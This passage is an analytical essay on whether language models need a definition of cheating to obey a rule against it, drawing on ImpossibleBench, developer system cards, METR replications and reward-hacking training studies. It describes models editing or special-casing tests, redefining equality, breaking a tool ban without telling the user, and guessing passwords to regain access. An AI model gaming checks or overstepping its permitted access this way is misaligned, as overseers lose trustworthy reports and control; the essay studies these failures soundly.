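A model can deliberately hide its cheating only if it has some idea of what its testers would count as cheating. This counts against the objection that a machine needs a test for wireheading before anyone can usefully tell it not to wirehead. A language model learns how people use words by training on an enormous amount of text, and its users give it instructions in ordinary English. If it has picked up the concept of cheating, nobody has to define cheating for it, though it might still disobey an instruction not to cheat.

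### Would a clever machine take the rule literally?

People were arguing about this long before language models could follow instructions well. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that a familiar story, in which a superintelligent machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip, contradicts itself. The machine has to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. Most people would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed the same thing.

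Loosemore argues that such a machine would know that its abstract concepts don't always fit the world, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. When its programmers protest that they never meant the drip, they give it strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. It can ignore them only if it treats its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that no intelligent machine could act on this doctrine while knowing how fallible its own reasoning is.

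If he is right, "don't wirehead yourself" needs no definition, because a machine clever enough to think of putting its thermometers in liquid nitrogen is also clever enough to see that the rule forbids it.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes part of Rob Bensinger's answer to an earlier version of this argument. Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a machine can understand exactly what its programmers meant and still not do it, because it follows the utility function they actually wrote. The programmers could try to add an instruction to adopt better goals once the machine is clever enough to understand them. But they would have to code this instruction before the machine could understand it, and any mistake in the code would still control the machine's behavior after it became clever enough to notice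 the mistake.

Bensinger's answer seems right for machines with an explicit utility function. Suppose the planet-cooling machine's function counts only low thermometer readings, and the engineers protest that they wanted a cooler planet. The machine can accept this as excellent evidence of what they wanted and still have no reason to doubt that liquid nitrogen produces the lowest readings. The protest would reveal an error in its reasoning only if its goal were already to do what the engineers meant.

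Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about code that makes a machine check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky warned that a machine built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore replied that a machine ordered to ask before acting would have to ask before it rewired anyone. Yudkowsky's machine treats approval as a score, so it can wirehead by manufacturing approval, whereas Loosemore's treats it as a condition on every act, much like the conditions in Weld and Etzioni's planner. The condition is safer, but programmers still have to work out how to build a machine that follows it.

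Another of Loosemore's arguments has held up better. He pointed out that the alarming stories assume a machine controlled entirely by explicit goal statements and utility calculations. He described an alternative in which behavior comes from a very large number of weak constraints acting together, most of which have no clear meaning individually. One badly worded goal would have much less influence in such a system. He noted that nobody had built a machine of the first kind with anything like human abilities, while about seven billion people were examples of the second. Language models are neural networks, so they are closer to the second kind. That makes them less likely to read an instruction in an absurdly literal way, but experiments are needed to find out whether they obey it.

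### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett returned to the dispute after OpenAI released GPT-4. He separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a machine understands what people value; whether it can tell people which outcomes are good, clearly and reliably enough for engineers to use its answers; and whether it cares about bringing those outcomes about.

Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. But he argues that they did expect it to be hard to specify what people value in a form engineers could use, and that GPT-4 was already fairly good at this. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended, even when their literal words suggested something else. Engineers could therefore ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its answers in place of a formula. Barnett does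 not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had said that the hard part was making the machine care. Some other critics argued that GPT-4's answers reflect only what people say they value, which may differ from what they would value after ideal reflection. Others argued that the serious problems begin with machines at least as capable as people. In one reply that Barnett quotes, the writer concedes that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to become so good with language so early.

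These replies do little to support the claim that a rule against wireheading needs a definition. The engineer needs only a machine that can recognize packing ice around a thermometer as cheating, not a complete account of human values. An ordinary person can recognize this without ideal reflection. MIRI's own research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares the problem to recognizing cats in pictures. A system can learn to do that from examples, even though programmers can hardly write down a rule for what a cat looks like.

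Bensinger's programmers had to write their instruction before the machine could understand it. A language model learns what words mean before anyone trains it to carry out tasks, so its developers can give it instructions it already understands. Bensinger's point that a machine can understand an instruction without caring about it still applies, but researchers can at least test whether models behave as if they cared.

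### Tasks that a model can finish only by cheating

To detect cheating, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks that come with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results, and altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task. In one example, the description implies that the answer for certain inputs is 2, but the altered test expects 3. They told the models to follow the description, even though doing so meant failing the test. Any model that passed had therefore cheated, so nobody had to judge its intentions from a transcript.

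The two sets of tasks were 103 hard, self-contained problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. Each task had a "one-off" version, in which one test required a wrong answer, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests required different answers to the same question. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed.

Cheating was common on the software repairs, even though Zhong and colleagues had carefully worded their instructions to reduce it. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off self-contained problems.

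The instructions always included the line "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". Some models edited the tests anyway, and this accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 often cheated without editing the tests. They wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how many times it had been called and changed its answer on the second call. They also redefined "equals" so that any comparison would succeed.

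These tricks comply with the wording of the rule, a small example of what the objection predicts for any rule that names a particular act. But the models were also told to follow the description, and the tricks plainly broke that instruction.

Zhong and colleagues tested four wordings of the instructions on the conflicting self-contained problems. In the loosest, they told the model to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. In another, they dropped the instruction to pass all the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under both wordings. In the strictest, they told the model to look critically at the tests, to stop and explain if it found a wrong one, and not to shape its code just to get past the tests. GPT-5 then cheated on about 1% of the problems, and o3 on 33%.

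The loosest wording is a poor test of obedience because it contains two incompatible instructions, and a model that cheats is still following one of them. The second wording is a fairer test, but it made little difference. The models may have taken the tests, and ten rounds of feedback about failing them, as a sign that passing was what mattered.

With the strictest wording, GPT-5 almost stopped using the tricks with counters and redefined comparisons, even though the wording is only a few sentences long and doesn't define cheating or list those tricks. The wording also made no significant difference to how well the models did on the original, solvable problems, so GPT-5 didn't avoid cheating by becoming overcautious. But o3 still cheated on a third of the impossible problems with the same wording. Better wording might have helped o3, but it seems more likely that o3 understood the rule about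 as well as GPT-5 and followed it less.

Wording mattered less on the software repairs. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose instruction with a strict one, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%.

The models cheated partly because they had no easy way to obey. The strict instruction told them to stop when they found a faulty test, but the set-up kept them working for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting their failures. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. So a good deal of the cheating came from models that stopped when given a way to.

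Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating almost to zero, more than any instruction did, but the models also did worse on the possible tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests kept most of the performance and reduced cheating mainly in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing the tests.

These rates overstate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Some passes may also have been mistakes rather than cheating. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program prefer new names for its settings over outdated ones. It followed the faulty test and made the program prefer an outdated name, explaining that this kept the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

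### Adding an instruction not to cheat

Anthropic has run similar tests on newer Claude models, comparing how often each one cheats with and without an instruction not to. Developers publish such results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety at release. The figures below for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 come from All Things How, a technology site that also gives the same coding figures for Opus 4.6.

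| Model | Kind of impossible task | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer through its screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 24% | 31.6% |

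The two Opus models cheated equally often on coding when nobody told them not to. An instruction not to cheat cut the rate by about a sixth for Opus 4.6 and by almost three-quarters for Opus 4.7. The newer model seems much better at following the instruction but no less inclined to cheat without it. If so, developers can improve obedience to a rule against cheating separately from the inclination to cheat, and without a new definition.

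Some of the differences may be due to small numbers of tasks. All the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. In that case, Opus 4.6's fall from 45% to 37.5% would be a difference of only three attempts, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% would be a difference of thirteen attempts, which is almost certainly a real effect. Opus 4.6's rise from 24% to 31.6% on screen-based tasks could also be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the instruction helped.

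Progress since then has been less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model behaves recklessly much less often than earlier models but ignores explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

### Arguing around a rule

The same system card describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 understood a rule and broke it anyway. The rule prohibited using command-line programs to fetch web pages. If the approved tools failed, the model was supposed to tell the user and suggest alternatives. When an approved tool couldn't open a page, the model fetched it with a command-line program.

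In its written reasoning, the model first called the instruction "unambiguous". It then decided that this reading would make the restriction absurd, because many pages would be out of reach. It concluded that the ban applied only when the approved tools could not retrieve the content, which seems to be the situation it was in. It didn't tell the user that it had broken the rule.

Anthropic also examined this case with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The translations suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would see its action, although nobody was training it. They also suggested that it had some awareness of being "deceptive" or "dishonest". The translations may be inaccurate, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the written reasoning, in which the model states the rule correctly before it looks for a way around it.

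Loosemore's argument didn't anticipate this problem. He expected an intelligent machine to use context to reject absurd readings of its instructions. Opus 5 did use context that way, but it rejected the intended reading as absurd.

Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. This rate is low, but a million completions could still contain nearly 100 attempts. The company also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found other cases in which the model got around a constraint by interpreting its wording narrowly.

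MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, with AI agents sometimes ignoring instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. It also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Some of those models may have sincerely misjudged what the user wanted, but that explanation is less plausible when a model quotes the instruction it is about to break.

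When METR asked o3 in 2025 about cheating the model had just done, o3 likewise identified its behavior as going against what the user intended.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small replication of METR's work, done as a one-week project on an AI safety course. The task given to o3 involved training a model, which o3 could fake by copying a finished reference model. A language model acting as judge found cheating in all ten runs. More precise instructions, which stated that o3 must train the model and could not copy the reference, didn't help.

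Adding one more line did help, reducing cheating from all ten runs to three out of ten. BlueDot, the organization behind the course, gives the line in its version of the write-up: "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification." Ten runs is very few, but the difference is probably not luck. If the line had no effect and seven of the twenty runs would have been honest anyway, the chance that all seven would come after the line was added is about 1 in 650.

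The precise instruction matters more for the objection because it named the forbidden act, which gave o3 something close to a definition, yet the instruction made no difference. The warning was much vaguer, since it didn't explain the word "cheating", but it gave the model a reason to comply. The author also saw signs that o3 knew it was being tested, and the threat of disqualification may have worked only for that reason. A model that avoids cheating to escape disqualification would presumably cheat again if it thought nobody would notice.

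### When the wording is at fault

A model can fail without disobeying its instructions. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, TheZvi quotes a case from Anthropic in which the model found a loophole in a written customer-service policy. The policy ruled out a modification the customer wanted, but the model reached the same result indirectly. When Anthropic reworded the policy to explain that it was meant to prevent the modification by any route, the model stopped using the loophole.

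Anthropic stated the purpose of the rule, and the model worked out which acts would defeat that purpose, roughly as a judge might with Hart's rule about vehicles in the park. Anthropic didn't have to list the indirect routes. This is quite strong evidence that a rule doesn't have to name every forbidden act. But Anthropic knew what to clarify only because the model had already used the loophole.

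It was also unclear whether the model had done anything wrong. The benchmark scored its solution as a failure. Anthropic described it as the kind of creative problem-solving that customers valued, while noting that similar behavior in other contexts could count as reward hacking. The disagreement was about what the policy's writers wanted, so, as with Armstrong's inspector, nobody could settle it by looking more closely at what the machine did.

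Developers can look for gaps in written rules before a model exploits them. Jifan Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2025 with model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer's models should behave. They gave several models the same difficult cases and looked for wide disagreement, which suggests that the specification is unclear or that two of its principles conflict. The method can miss gaps, because models that learned from similar text may agree on a reading that the developers never intended.

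Google DeepMind has tried giving robots "constitutions", lists of principles in ordinary language, partly inspired by Asimov's laws, that a language model uses to decide whether a robot should do something. Its ASIMOV benchmark (2025) tests whether models recognize unsafe situations and instructions. A model that does well on it probably has a good enough concept of harm for most household purposes, even though nobody has defined harm for it. However, recognizing that an act is unsafe when someone asks is easier than avoiding the act when it is the only way to finish a job.

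Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, revised in 2026, generally favours good judgement over fixed rules and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few of the gravest harms. Judgement can handle cases that a rule's writers didn't foresee, but it also lets a model reason its way out of an inconvenient instruction, as Opus 5 did with the web page.

A rule against wireheading probably needs both specific and general instructions. "Do not modify the tests" is easy to check but leaves other ways to cheat, while "Don't cheat" covers them all but leaves more room for argument. The strictest wording in *ImpossibleBench* combined a fixed prohibition with a statement of what mattered and an instruction for what to do if the two conflicted, which may be why it worked so well for GPT-5.

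### How an instruction changes what training teaches

The instruction can also matter during training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns when its training rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, through either specially written documents or its prompt. They then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used to train real models.

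The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to share its developers' aims. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a summary of the study, reports that misbehavior scores rose on every evaluation at about the time successful cheating passed 2%.

The researchers could reduce this wider misbehavior by changing what they told the model about cheating. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a set of notes on the study, describes this remedy, called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. A model that cheats with permission is less likely to misbehave in other ways than one that cheats without it.

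The words probably matter because they change what the reward reinforces. If the model is rewarded for cheating that it believes is forbidden, training strengthens a willingness to do forbidden things. If it believes the cheating is allowed, training strengthens something much more like playing a game by its rules, even though the code may be identical. Armstrong made the same point with his button, except that here the model's own understanding of what its developers want affects how it develops.

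This suggests that telling a model not to cheat could backfire. Suppose developers put "don't cheat" in every training prompt, and their monitor misses 15% of the cheating. Each undetected case rewards the model for ignoring a clear instruction. Over many training episodes, the model might learn that people write this instruction but don't enforce it. The instruction would then do more harm than good, and the developers could do better by permitting the cheating they can't detect. But a model with permission still gets practice at cheating, and its good behavior after training then depends on its noticing that the permission no longer applies.

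Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large model on 80 environments with known loopholes. To get a high score in simulated tests, the trained model broke explicit limits on its authority, which it never did before this training.

### Where obedience is still uncertain

All this is strong evidence that a machine doesn't need an explicit definition of wireheading to follow a rule against it, and some of the best of that evidence comes from the models' failures. Opus 5 stated its rule correctly before breaking it, and o3 could recognize that its cheating was unwelcome, so a better definition would probably not have changed what either model did.

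The evidence is much less reassuring about whether a model will follow the rule in unusual cases. Most failures came when the honest course was to give up, because the tests were impossible or the permitted tool couldn't open the page. Training usually rewards a model for finishing its task, so models have plausibly had much less practice at stopping. Like Asimov's robot on Mercury, they had conflicting instructions, and they often followed the order to finish over the rule.

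Developers can make such cases easier by giving the model an acceptable way to stop, as Zhong and colleagues did. But they can do this only for cases they foresee, and a generally intelligent machine will meet many others. For example, Anthropic reports that during one evaluation, an intermediate version of Claude Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another route that was still open.

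More capable models won't necessarily be more obedient. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on the software repairs, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, possibly because a model has to understand a program fairly well before it can fake a result. Ability therefore helps a model both understand the rule and get around it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how developers train the model.

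For the hospital program, engineers could now explain in a paragraph that the records must reflect patients' actual condition. A language model would probably identify reminding clerks only about recoveries as a violation of this rule. The engineers would still have to find out whether the model would stop sending those reminders when its score depended on them.
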